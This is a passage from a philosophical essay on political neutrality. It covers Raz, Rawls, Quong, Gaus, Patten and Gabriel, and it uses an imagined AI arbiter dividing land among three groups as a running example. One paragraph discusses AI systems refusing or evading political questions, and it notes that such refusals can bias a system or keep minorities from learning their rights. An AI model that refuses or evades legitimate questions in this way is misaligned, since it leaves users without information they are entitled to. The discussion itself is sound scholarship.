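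Expectations provide a usable baseline where there is a settled practice. If Uruguay had shipped fuel to both sides every month for ten years and then cut one of them off a week into the war, it would clearly have hindered that side. Without a settled practice, opposing governments can reasonably expect different things. One might assume that any trading nation sells to whoever pays, while its enemy assumes that distant countries will stay out of the war. Expectations are least useful to a new kind of arbiter, such as an AI dividing up empty land, because people have had little reason to expect anything from it.

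In *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion*, Sadurski (1990) discusses a case in which the choice of baseline mattered. A Seventh-day Adventist lost her job for refusing to work on Saturdays, and the state then denied her unemployment benefits. Compared with other people who turned down available work, she was asking for a privilege. Compared with Christians who could keep their jobs while resting on Sundays, her religion put her at a disadvantage. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled the denial unconstitutional.

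Sadurski argues that people largely agree about what "neutrality" means but disagree about why the state should be neutral. The reference entry *Neutrality, Political* takes a similar view of the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact. So there can be rational grounds for choosing a baseline after all. If the purpose of neutrality is that nobody should lose their livelihood for their religion, the arbiter should measure what the woman lost. But some people will reject that purpose, and an arbiter who relies on it faces Perry's question about justification again.

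### Food and weapons

Even with an agreed baseline, the arbiter has to know how much of the parties' lives to consider. Comprehensive neutrality, in Raz's terms, means helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to their conflict. Narrow neutrality covers only the activities and resources they would not want without the conflict. A country that keeps selling food to one side in a war, but sells weapons to neither, is narrowly neutral because people need food in peacetime too. It isn't comprehensively neutral, because the food also helps that side's soldiers fight.

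Raz thought that a conflict about how to live is comprehensive. The whole of life goes into pursuing a good life, so the state has nothing comparable to the peacetime food supply to set aside. Sadurski disagreed, because most conceptions of the good depend heavily on some things and hardly at all on others. Someone who wants to be a priest under a militantly atheist government will not feel compensated by better sports facilities or more foreign travel, so a state trying to treat him neutrally can concentrate on the resources that priests need. Iwasa objects that letting him become a priest defeats people whose ideal is an atheist community.

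Whether Sadurski or Raz is right seems to depend on what the arbiter controls. Sadurski's approach suits permission to open a seminary, which matters a great deal to a few people and very little to most others. Raz's description better fits the arbiter of the 900 square kilometres, who controls land and energy. People can use these for almost anything, and every square kilometre that the hedonists build on is one that the preservationists lose.

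### Did Raz think neutrality was impossible?

According to Iwasa, Raz showed that neutrality is "chimerical" and that we can't even approximate it. But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) quotes Raz as writing that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and proposes eight ways for AI systems to approximate it.

The evidence suggests Raz meant that only complete neutrality is impossible. He headed his section "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", and he would not have needed the word "strict" if he had meant to rule out every degree of neutrality. The passage about baselines is also weaker evidence against this reading than Iwasa suggests. Iwasa's quotation from it begins at the word "claims", so Raz was probably reporting an argument rather than giving his own view. Iwasa also suggests that a state could come close to neutrality by supplying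 far too much of a good, which is possible only if neutrality has degrees.

Even if neutrality comes in degrees, an arbiter still has to specify a baseline to say that one decision is closer to neutral than another.

### Three traders and one thermostat

Iwasa thinks Raz made the problem too easy by considering only two parties. In Iwasa's arithmetical example, three people want −4, 6 and 1. Suppose they are traders who share a cold store, and the numbers are temperatures in degrees Celsius. No thermostat setting is equally far from all three preferred temperatures.

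Iwasa judges neutrality by how far each person ends up from what they want, which is neutrality of effect. The traders could instead take turns, each setting the thermostat every third day. Over three days, the traders who want −4 and 6 would each be off by a total of 15 degrees, and the trader who wants 1 would be off by 10. The trader who wants 1 still does best, but all three have equal control over the thermostat. Taking turns is therefore neutral in treatment, which Iwasa's arithmetic doesn't measure. Iwasa also claims that neutrality is only possible if we can measure conceptions of the good, but the traders can take turns without measuring how much anyone suffers from the cold.

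Patten doubts that anybody wants neutrality of effect, because it would condemn even basic freedoms. Boring and unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them than when the law forbids them to leave. A fair distribution of resources makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't usually think they owe compensation in either case. Tahzib (2019) writes in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* that all but a tiny minority of writers on the subject reject neutrality of effect, on the grounds that any law is bound to help some ways of life more than others.

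Some philosophers want the state to even out the benefits its policies give to different conceptions of the good. But DeVries (2020) notes that none of them would compensate neo-Nazis when a policy benefits everyone else more. So they need a standard for deciding which conceptions deserve compensation.

Ackerman replied to this kind of criticism that neutrality is not a way of judging decisions by their outcomes, and Sofianopoulos thinks this makes the criticism irrelevant. But it doesn't follow that only the reasons behind a decision matter. Patten describes legislators who have no view about whether the doctrines of the majority's church are true, but establish it because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority. Their reason doesn't rank one religion above another, yet most people would say the state has taken a side. We can see this from the special status the state gives one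 church, without measuring how well each church does afterwards.

### The status quo as a baseline

People who call inaction neutral usually take the status quo as their baseline. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that this baseline is a choice like any other. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day. The Court thought that the law took the bakers' side against their employers and that leaving things alone was neutral. But how hard each side could bargain depended on the law of property and contract, which the government had made and enforced. A baker accepted long hours partly because the law would stop him from taking bread he hadn't paid for. Sunstein objected that the Court treated one set of legal rules as if it were part of nature. The Court used a different baseline in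 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* and described the absence of one as in effect a subsidy for unscrupulous employers.

The strongest part of Sadurski's appeal to expectations is that the status quo can be a reasonable baseline because people have made plans around it. But some people expect little because others have always treated them badly. An arbiter that measures help and hindrance against what they expect will conclude that giving them nothing does them no harm.

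In some areas, the state can't simply do nothing. Ferdman (2017) points out in *From Inevitable Establishment to Mutual Exclusion* that a state can do without an official church, but it has to run its courts and schools in some language. It also has to have some pattern of land use. A rule that every home must have two parking spaces promotes a society built around cars, and if there are no rules, the pattern depends on whoever builds first. Ferdman argues that neutrality may be possible for languages, because people can speak several in the same place, but not for land, because nobody can build a factory on a piece of ground and also leave it as it was. This seems too strong for a large territory, where an arbiter can give different areas to different groups, though it does apply to the preservationists, who ideally want the whole territory.

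### Refusing to rule

If the arbiter refuses to decide between the three groups, the outcome depends on the rules already in force. If the law keeps everyone off the land until there is a ruling, the preservationists get all 900 square kilometres. If there is no such law, the other two groups will start building. Suppose each of their members can occupy a tenth of a square kilometre a year, and the preservationists can't hold any land because they won't build or fence anything. After a year, the 6,000 hedonists have 600 square kilometres and the 2,000 observant have the 200 they need. The hedonists fill the remaining 100 in another two months.

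Either outcome could serve as the baseline for judging a ruling. The table shows how much land each group gains or loses relative to each baseline if the arbiter gives every group 300 square kilometres.

| Baseline | Hedonists | Observant | Preservationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law keeps the land empty | +300 | +300 | −600 |
| Anyone may build | −400 | +100 | +300 |

Whether the equal split badly harms the preservationists or saves them from a loss depends on which of the two baselines we use. Formulas for fair bargaining have a similar problem, because they measure each side's gains against what it would have without an agreement.

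Fisher and colleagues, citing Iwasa, write that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. That was true of the quarrel between the two children, because only strength was left to decide it. But where a law already keeps builders out, refusing to rule favours the preservationists, even though they are the smallest group. Abstaining helps whoever does best under the default, and an arbiter can often predict who that will be.

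An AI system that refuses to answer is in a similar position. Fisher and colleagues list refusal as one way to approximate neutrality, but they warn that it could keep a minority group from learning what its rights are. They add that a system becomes biased overall if it refuses political questions from one side only. Another of their techniques is avoidance, in which the system says something related without answering the question. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the system replies that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may take this as an endorsement of that share.

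An arbiter can still have good reasons to abstain. It may lack the authority or the knowledge to decide. These reasons don't depend on ranking pleasure above prayer, so abstaining can be neutral in justification. Montefiore thought that someone who stays out of a conflict can remain neutral even if this helps one side, so long as they don't stay out in order to help that side. A judge with no stake has no selfish reason to help either side. But the parties can exploit an arbiter that abstains predictably. If everyone knows that it never rules on religious disputes, whoever benefits if the arbiter doesn't rule has a reason to call the dispute religious.

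The arbiter might order everyone to stay off the land for a year while it thinks. That would be a one-year ruling in the preservationists' favour. It may still be sensible, because the arbiter can allow building later but can't bring back an old forest once builders have cleared it. The hedonists could reply that they can't get the year back either.

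## Political liberals: neutrality among reasonable views

A year's ban on building helps the preservationists, but most defenders of neutrality judge an arbiter by its reasons, not its effects. The arbiter could justify the ban by saying that people can build later but nobody can put back an old forest. A hedonist can accept that reason without agreeing that wild nature matters more than pleasure, which they could not do if the reason were that building there would be an offence against nature.

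Political liberals build on this difference. They hold that an authority should justify its basic rules by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever their views of a good life. Tahzib, a perfectionist, notes that philosophers have mostly understood neutrality this way, as a matter of justification.

The case for the view is strong because it assumes little. Nobody has to believe that all ways of life are equally good, or that we can't know which is best. People with different religions have to live under one set of laws, and the state will force those who object to obey. If the state can give them a reason they accept, it isn't relying on force alone. A judge who gives only such reasons also leaves open whether the loser's way of life is good.

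### Behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls first tried to find such reasons by imagining people who choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their conceptions of the good. He called this the original position, and said the choosers were behind a "veil of ignorance". In *A Theory of Justice*, the veil hides even their psychological quirks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they do know some general psychology, economics and biology, and they know that they share certain fundamental interests.

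The parties, as Rawls calls them, receive a list of the main conceptions of justice from the history of political thought. Each looks for the one that will best allow her to pursue her aims, whatever they turn out to be. She won't choose a state church, for example, because the church might not be hers. Since the parties are all in the same position, Rawls concludes that whatever they agree on is fair. He thinks they would choose his two principles on liberty and inequality.

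A party who doesn't know what she wants still needs a way to compare outcomes. Rawls gave her a list of primary goods, such as rights, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life, and assumed she would want more of them rather than less.

Rawls meant the veil of ignorance for a society's basic institutions, not for single disputes. But suppose the arbiter puts the hedonists, the observant and the preservationists behind it and asks them to choose a rule for dividing their 900 square kilometres. They could compare the possible rules in at least three ways.

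| What the arbiter equalises | Smallest holding per person | Lowest satisfaction | Average satisfaction of all 9,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land per group | 5 hectares | 33% | 48% |
| Land per person | 10 hectares | 11% | 68% |
| Satisfaction | 4.5 hectares | 45% | 45% |

A cautious chooser who measures satisfaction will pick the rule that equalises it, because then nobody falls below 45 per cent. A cautious chooser who measures land will pick equal land per person, and so will someone who maximises average satisfaction. Rawls's parties compare primary goods, and land is the nearest thing to one here, so they would probably divide it equally per person. The veil prevents people from favouring their own group, but the result still depends on what they measure.

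### Nagel's objection

Thomas Nagel made a more general version of this complaint in *Rawls on Justice* (1973). He argued that the original position presupposes a liberal, individualistic conception of the good. In a passage that Patten quotes, Nagel says that on this conception the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", as long as it doesn't interfere with other people's rights. Primary goods are useful to almost everyone, but more useful to someone whose good is private than to someone whose good depends on how the neighbours live. Adina Schwartz, another early critic, pointed out that once the veil is lifted, a party might discover that she is a socialist who would rather live in a less wealthy society.

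Some observant people may believe that living well requires a town where nobody works on the day of rest. Under equal liberty, each of them can keep the day, but the shop next door can open. This looks like a small loss to the parties behind the veil of ignorance, because they are thinking about liberties and resources, and the observant have plenty of both.

Rawls claimed that someone in the original position sees human life from all social and temporal points of view. Philip Pettit denied this in *A Theory of Justice?* (1974), arguing that the original position doesn't let a theorist step outside his own place and time or speak for people in distant cultures. We might think of Rawls as an arbitrator who wants the parties to agree on principles and so sets the ground rules for their argument. He decides what they may take into account, and he will have his own views about what is relevant.

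Will Kymlicka and Jeremy Waldron both criticised Nagel's objection. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Kymlicka (1989) distinguishes three versions of the charge that the liberal state favours individualistic ways of life, and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. In the liberals' favour, people can pool individual rights and resources. If each of the 2,000 observant gets ten hectares, they can sign the land over to a common trust and write the day of rest into every lease. They would then have used individual property rights to create a town where nobody works that day. But this doesn't help a believer who thinks the hedonists must keep the day of rest too. Kymlicka also grants that the critics raised important questions about the state, society and culture that both sides had ignored.

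Patten credits Waldron's *Legislation and Moral Neutrality* (1989) with a valuable discussion of how people can be neutral for reasons that are not neutral. The United States, for instance, might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has also stayed out. Patten calls this neutrality "downstream" because it follows from other values. A downstream neutralist can agree with Nagel that the starting point is liberal and still defend neutrality. This answers the charge of incoherence but concedes much of what Perry and Fish argued, since the arbiter's deepest reason for being neutral is one that some people reject.

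### Rawls's later view

Rawls came to think that a free society would never agree on a single philosophy, even a liberal one. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. He attributed it to the "burdens of judgment", the ordinary difficulties of reasoning about hard questions. Evidence is complicated, important concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently because they have lived different lives. Someone who has nursed a dying parent may give more weight to pain than someone who has always been healthy, without either of them being mistaken.

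The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* gives Rawls's two conditions for being reasonable. Reasonable people are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to abide by them if others do. They also accept the burdens of judgment, and therefore accept that they shouldn't use political power to enforce a view that other reasonable people reject.

Rawls hoped that people with different reasonable views could reach an overlapping consensus, in which they agree on principles of justice for politics and each supports them for reasons drawn from their own wider outlook. Religious believers might support freedom of religion because they believe God does not value forced worship, and hedonists because persecution causes suffering. The existence of such a consensus mattered to Rawls, but he didn't think citizens should inspect each other's reasons for joining it.

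Rawls thought citizens should use public reason when they argue about the constitution or basic justice. This means appealing to political values such as equal liberty and equality of opportunity, and to plain facts and uncontroversial science. The duty falls most heavily on judges, officials and candidates for office, and it is a moral duty with no legal penalty. In his later work, Rawls allowed people to bring religious arguments into politics at any point, as long as they supplied public reasons in due course.

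An arbiter following Rawls can't say that God gave the land to the observant or that pleasure is the only good, but can say that everyone who has to live with the division counts equally. This restriction constrains the hedonists as well as the observant, though critics often call it disguised secularism. Some people find it odd to make important decisions while ignoring what might be the most important truths. Defenders compare the restriction to a criminal trial, where the court cares about the truth but still excludes certain kinds of evidence.

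The preservationists are harder to accommodate, because public reason may not settle how to treat nature. The answer seems to depend on claims that reasonable people dispute. In such cases, defenders of public reason suggest that people look for a compromise, draw lots or put off the decision, though delay may favour the preservationists.

### Whose agreement counts?

Charles Larmore proposed that when two people disagree about one thing but still want to solve a problem together, each should set aside the beliefs the other rejects and retreat to common ground, as people often do in ordinary arguments. From there they may be able to settle the disagreement or get around it. The hedonists will never agree that the day of rest is sacred, but both groups may agree that nobody sleeps well next to an all-night resort, and that could be enough to get a curfew.

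Respect is one reason to retreat to neutral ground, even for someone strong enough to win without doing so. Larmore argues that if we impose principles on a person by threats alone, we treat them merely as an object of coercion, so our principles should be "as justifiable to that person as they presumably are to us". Others reply that you can also respect people by telling them the whole truth as you see it. Tahzib instead supports public justification because it makes a kind of friendship possible among citizens.

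Political liberals also disagree about how much people must agree on. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Jonathan Quong says that political liberals should justify laws only to the reasonable people who would live in a well-ordered liberal society. Such people already believe that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. Quong acknowledges that this doesn't justify liberalism to anyone who rejects those ideas. He compares this limit to the question "why be moral?", which he thinks nobody can answer without using some moral notions.

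An advantage of this approach is that justice doesn't depend on what people happen to believe. If half the country became racist, political liberals would not have to revise their principles to suit the racists. Critics call the approach sectarian. Quong objects when perfectionists coerce people on the basis of ideals those people don't share, but he seems to allow the same coercion of people who don't share liberal ideals.

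Gerald Gaus included many more people. He held that a moral rule has authority over a person only if, after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own values, they would have sufficient reason to accept it. Different people can accept the same rule for different reasons, a view known as convergence. Suppose the arbiter proposes to keep all buildings a kilometre from the river. The observant want clean water for ritual washing, the hedonists want to swim, and the preservationists want to protect the otters. Gaus would count these different reasons as enough to justify the rule, while Quong would look for a reason that all three groups could recognise as valid, such as public health.

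Quong suspects that convergence makes people insincere, since it lets them offer others reasons that they themselves think are bad. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, Rawls allowed people to argue from another person's beliefs when both know that this is what they are doing. An AI arbiter with no religion could openly reason this way with each of the three groups.

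The more serious worry about Gaus's view is that almost any rule will give somebody a good reason to reject it. Gaus replied that people should compare a proposed rule with having no rule at all, which is usually worse. To test this reply, suppose that without a rule the groups would fight over the land, and that the hedonists expect to end up with 400 square kilometres, the observant with 120 and the preservationists with 50, while fires ruin the rest. The hedonists will reject equal land per group, which gives them only 300. The observant will reject equal satisfaction, which gives them only 90. Equal land per person is the only one of the three rules everyone prefers to a fight.

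If the observant were weaker and expected only 80 square kilometres from a fight, they would have to accept equal satisfaction as well. Gaus didn't expect philosophers to choose between rules that everyone can accept. He thought societies gradually settle on one, in a way that depends on their history. If the hedonists could instead build on 700 square kilometres without a fight, they would reject all three rules. So Gaus's test doesn't require the arbiter to rank anybody's way of life, but it does favour groups that would do well without an agreement.

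### The asymmetry objection

Political liberals let the state act on a disputed view of justice but not on a disputed view of the good life. Critics call this difference arbitrary, because people disagree about taxes, abortion and the distribution of wealth as thoughtfully and stubbornly as they disagree about God.

Quong replies by distinguishing justificatory disagreements, in which people share a standard for assessing the arguments but reach different conclusions, from foundational ones, in which they share no such standard. Fowler and Stemplowska (2014), in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, retell two of his examples. Mike opposes recreational drugs because of God's word, while Sara is an atheist who thinks that morality concerns only how we treat other people. Their disagreement is foundational because nothing they both believe could settle it. Sara also has a justificatory disagreement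 with Tony about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. She appeals to equality of opportunity and he appeals to religious freedom, but each recognises the other's value as important. If Tony wins a fair vote, Sara can accept the result because the policy rests on a value she holds too, which wouldn't be true if Mike won.

Quong holds that disagreements about justice between reasonable people are always justificatory, because he defines reasonable people as sharing the ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. Disagreements about the good life are often foundational.

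Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much people have to share for their disagreement to count as justificatory. If a general commitment to freedom and equality is enough, then Alice and Rob have a justificatory disagreement even when she thinks privacy at work is a value and he doesn't. But if Rob loses the vote, he has to live under a policy based on a value he rejects, which is what was supposed to be wrong with letting Mike win. If people must accept every value their opponents cite, then many ordinary disagreements about justice are foundational. Fowler and Stemplowska also ask why Mike and Sara couldn't agree to settle their dispute by a vote. Quong answers that a fair procedure isn't enough for a liberal, since the policy would still rest on a reason that some reasonable citizens can't accept.

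Quong's distinction is real, since it matters to a loser whether the winner's argument rests on something she believes. But it doesn't match the line between justice and the good very well. Quong himself notes that there is little disagreement about the harm of heavy drinking. In the dispute over the land, the hedonists and the observant could argue about whether to count groups or people while agreeing that everyone is equal. The preservationists say that the forest has a claim of its own. This looks like a point about justice, yet they may share no test with the others that could settle it. Quong can keep his division by calling them unreasonable if they reject the idea that justice is about fairness between citizens, but then the division holds mostly because of how he defines "reasonable".

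Gaus avoids the asymmetry by accepting that people can reasonably disagree about justice too, and requiring rules of justice to pass the same test as everything else. Quong objects that hardly any useful principle would pass. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection to Political Liberalism* takes the asymmetry objection further, arguing that people can reasonably disagree about reciprocity itself, the commitment to offer others terms they can accept. If so, reasonable disagreement extends to the foundations of political liberalism.

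### Does the principle pass its own test?

Steven Wall raised a related objection in 2002. Political liberals say that a moral or political rule has authority over people only if all of them, or all the reasonable ones, can accept its justification. Wall argued that this principle is itself such a rule and that some reasonable people reject it, so it has no authority by its own standard.

Political liberals could reply to Perry that they never hoped to persuade theocrats or Stalinists. Wall's version of the objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns the reasonable people whose agreement political liberals say they need.

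Wall thought the principle could not be defended by deriving it from something everyone shares, such as respect for persons. Some people will reject any idea of respect rich enough to require public reason, and an idea thin enough for everyone to accept would not show that we need public reason.

Sameer Bajaj replies that the principle doesn't apply to itself, because it only states a condition that coercion has to meet and doesn't coerce anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this may assume that inaction needs less justification than force. That assumption is doubtful for an arbiter, since refusing to rule can give one group the whole territory. Gaus argued instead that the principle is a claim about moral justification, not one of the moral rules that need justifying. But people use it as a moral rule when they say that a law is illegitimate and that they may resist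 it.

David Estlund accepted that the principle applies to itself and thought it could pass its own test, but he also saw that passing isn't enough. If Albert accepts the principle that no moral principle is valid unless he accepts it, that principle passes its own test, but this gives nobody else a reason to care what Albert thinks. Political liberals who let only reasonable people judge their principle, and count people as reasonable partly because they accept it, are in a similar position. Estlund concluded that political liberals must claim that their basic principle is true, not merely that reasonable people accept it.

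Others hope that reasonable people will each accept the principle for their own reasons, as Gaus allows with other rules. Critics reply that this can succeed only if we define reasonable people as those who accept the principle.

Estlund's reply seems the best of these, though it conflicts with Rawls's claim that political liberalism "does without the concept of truth". Larmore had already treated respect as the reason for seeking common ground, not as part of that common ground. Estlund and Larmore both take the side that people are owed reasons they can accept, and then try to avoid taking sides about how to live.

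### Which of the observant are reasonable?

This neutrality depends on who counts as reasonable. Quong considers people unreasonable if they reject the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation, the freedom and equality of citizens, or the fact of reasonable pluralism. This test doesn't separate religious people from secular ones, since a hedonist who would seize farms from the observant to build a bigger resort is unreasonable by it.

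Suppose three observant families farm next to each other. The first thinks the hedonists are wrong about life but believes honest people can fail to recognise a revelation. The second is just as peaceful and supports equal rights for everyone, but believes the revelation is obvious and only pride keeps people from seeing it. The third believes the revealed law binds everyone on the land, and would close the resort if it had the power. Most political liberals would call the first family reasonable and the third unreasonable.

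The second family is willing to cooperate on fair terms and would vote the same way as the first. But it thinks the hedonists disagree because of sin, so it rejects the burdens of judgment and doesn't meet Rawls's definition of reasonable. The arbiter would have to exclude the family because of its theology of unbelief, which is the sort of doctrine political liberals want an arbiter to leave alone. Several philosophers have argued that reasonable people needn't accept the burdens of judgment. Dropping that requirement is sensible for an arbiter that mainly needs people to keep to fair terms, but Rawls used the burdens of judgment to explain why believers would agree to keep their religion out of basic political arguments.

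The arbiter doesn't have to justify its rules to people excluded in this way. If the second family complains that a rule makes no sense on its view of the world, the arbiter has no duty to find a better reason. But excluding the family doesn't mean taking its land. Quong insists that unreasonable citizens have the same basic entitlements as everyone else, although what else an arbiter owes them is a further question.

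The first family might fail the test too. Suppose the revealed law allows only sons to inherit farms. If accepting the equality of citizens includes accepting equal inheritance, the family fails, along with a large share of the world's religious believers. If it doesn't, the arbiter may be unable to justify equal inheritance to everyone. Susan Moller Okin raised this kind of worry about political liberalism and equality for women, though many political liberals think shared political values support a good deal of gender equality.

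Joseph Raz thought the difficulty was general. If political liberals need the agreement of people as they are, they will get very little. If they need only the agreement of people who reason well and hold the right values, they might as well say that their principles are correct. Quong more or less accepts the second description of his view, since he never meant public justification to substitute for consent.

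### Fair principles for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher with a doctorate in political theory, applied this approach to AI. He argued that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found the true theory, they probably couldn't convince everybody else by evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagreed, and could end in a form of domination.

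Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for AI that people with different moral views could accept. One is to look for an overlapping consensus across the world, perhaps on human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against violence are widely accepted but leave most of an AI system's decisions open. Rights to things like health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. He finds the same problem in AI ethics guidelines. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed on what these meant and how to apply them.

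Another way is to ask what people would choose for AI from behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would want it to be safe and suggests, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control. They might also require it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off, in which case an AI system wouldn't count as aligned until it had helped the world's poorest people. The last way is to combine people's actual views by voting or some other method, which raises the question of who votes and under what rules.

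These proposals have the same boundary as political liberalism. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and wants a process that includes "all who are willing to cooperate in this venture". When he discusses AI systems that learn values from human behaviour, he asks whether the data should exclude people who are "unreasonable (fundamentalists)". Religiously observant people would have good reason to care about the answer.

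He also suspects that the technology isn't equally suited to every morality. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which resembles utilitarianism much more than a morality of rights or strict rules. If he is right, developers might find it easier to build an arbiter that reasons like the hedonists than one that can reason from revealed law, even if they didn't want to favour either.

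Gabriel added in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), that even a worldwide consensus can be wrong, as some past ones may have been. This is a problem for anyone who seeks fair principles instead of true ones. An AI system aligned with the overlapping consensus of an age that accepted slavery would have accepted slavery too. Gabriel wants the process to allow for moral error, but people can recognise an error in something everyone accepts only by appealing to a standard that isn't yet part of the consensus.

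Gabriel and others later tested the veil on people. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst off, and more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. This is encouraging evidence about sharing. But the studies hid only how well off the participants were, and they still knew their own beliefs about the good life, so the result is only weak evidence of how hedonists and believers would choose. Other researchers have since put language models behind the veil.

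In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because its developers also need to be able to justify its behaviour to the other people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes.

This would suit the disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026, which needs people to supply its criteria. The first two observant families could help choose those criteria. So could the third, but if it persuaded everyone else that the revealed law should bind the whole territory, Gabriel would have to choose between accepting the result of a fair process and keeping the freedom and equality that made the process fair.

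## Neutral treatment as a matter of degree

An arbiter can give a reason that everyone accepts and still make a lopsided decision. Suppose the 900 square kilometres have only one spring, and the arbiter gives it to the observant because having a single owner will prevent fights over it. All three groups agree that fights are bad, but two of them now have to buy their water.

Patten divides a political decision into the state's intentions (*I*), the policy it adopts (*P*), and the effects it can expect that policy to have (*E*). Most writers had tested either *I* or *E* for neutrality, but Patten thinks this is a mistake and proposes testing *P* instead.

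### Between intentions and effects

Patten thinks the two usual tests leave defenders of neutrality with a dilemma. A test of intentions permits an official church if the legislators only want to strengthen the state, while a test of effects condemns even freedom of speech and religion.

His alternative, neutrality of treatment, compares only what the state puts in, such as money, permissions and taxes. In one of Patten's examples, the state taxes the goods people need for one way of life at 15 per cent and the goods they need for a rival at 25 per cent. If the lower rate applies to prayer books and the higher one to surfboards, the state has treated surfers worse, even if the legislators have no view about whether praying is better than surfing and the tax persuades no surfer to give up.

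The town field is the reverse case, since softball and cricket players have the same right to book it even though only softball thrives.

On this view, neutrality can come in degrees. Tax rates of 15 and 16 per cent are closer to neutral than rates of 15 and 25 per cent. Patten also treats neutrality as a pro tanto reason, meaning one that has some weight but that a stronger reason can override. It has the most weight when a policy affects religion, family, sexuality or art, where people find it especially important to live by their own values.

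Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, replies that the established church shows only that neutral reasons are not enough. A state could insist on both neutral reasons and equal treatment. This seems sensible, because a test of treatment alone also misses some things. In *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, Patten answers two cases that Chiara Cordelli raised against him: a state that passes equal laws but justifies them on theological grounds, and a state that declares a symbolic preference for one religion without changing anybody's opportunities. He says that a further principle could condemn the theological motive. To address the symbolic preference, he adds to his theory, suggesting that people should also have fair access to the state's symbols.

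### Neutral for reasons that are not neutral

Critics such as Nagel and Perry found that liberal neutrality rests on values that some people reject. This is a serious objection to treating neutrality as a master principle that limits which other values the state may rely on. It is a weaker objection to a "downstream" view, which derives neutrality from other values. Patten gives the example of constitution-makers who protect speech whatever its content because they think free debate reveals the truth and makes people better off. Their rule is neutral between speakers, even though their reason for adopting it is not neutral in any deep sense.

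Patten's own upstream value is a fair opportunity for self-determination. By self-determination he means being able to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good that one actually holds. He thinks this matters partly because activities don't usually make a person's life better unless that person values them, and partly because living by one's own commitments is part of autonomy. He can agree with anyone who objects that this is a liberal value.

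The drawback of Patten's account is that the state has no reason to be neutral towards conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. He imagines a racist who wants to receive public services in an all-white setting. Patten thinks the racist has no claim to this, not even one that other people's interests outweigh, because refusing him is necessary to protect the equal citizenship of others and so leaves his opportunity fair.

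Patten adds that anyone who demands neutral treatment for such a view contradicts himself, since he wants the state to respect his opportunity while denying the same opportunity to others. This argument works against people who ask for neutrality, but not against the observant family who would close the hedonists' resort because they believe the revealed law binds everyone. The family never asked for a fair opportunity; they say that the law is true, which is consistent with everything else they believe. The arbiter can still refuse them, but only by rejecting part of their value system.

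Patten also excludes conceptions of the good that are so worthless that people are better off failing at them, even if they never find anything better to do. He calls this a small concession to perfectionism. An arbiter that uses this exclusion has to decide which ways of life are that worthless, though such cases would be rare.

A harder problem is that other people can also start from a prior view of what justice requires. Lister imagines a perfectionist who accepts equal treatment but thinks that justice requires a fair opportunity to flourish, which includes having meaningful work. This perfectionist would judge an economy partly by how widely it spreads meaningful jobs, and would owe nothing extra to people who could have had one but chose money instead. Patten (2015), in *Equal Recognition*, answers that some people, rightly or wrongly, prefer leisure to meaningful work and may end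 up with fewer resources for the lives they want. That is a real drawback, but the perfectionist may think it justified. Patten avoids hidden partisanship by stating his starting point openly, but his opponents can do the same.

### Paying for other people's lacrosse

Someone could accept the value of self-determination and still ask why it requires equal treatment. Patten's argument builds on a passage in Rawls about taxes. Rawls thought that once a society's basic institutions are just, people who want extra public goods should pay for them in proportion to how much they benefit. Suppose a town spends general taxes on an expensive lacrosse ground and builds nothing comparable for anybody else. Residents who don't care about lacrosse have less money for their own pursuits. The town can reply that anyone may take up lacrosse, but these residents don't want to.

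Now suppose the town puts a special tax on lacrosse to fund schools. Everyone needs schools, so Rawls's rule about extras doesn't apply, yet it still seems unfair to make lacrosse players pay for them. An income tax also leaves people with less to spend on the lives they want, but it doesn't single out one pursuit.

Patten uses the same reasoning against a state that tries to move people towards better ways of life. Suppose a surf club costs $1,000 a year to run and has 100 members, who pay $10 each. The state decides that opera is better than surfing and subsidises it until 60 of the members switch. The other 40 now pay $25 each for their club, on top of their taxes for the opera. Even if the state is right about opera, the people it failed to persuade are worse off. Patten allows that a small subsidy, though slightly unfair, might be justified if it saved opera from disappearing.

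### Three ways to treat people equally

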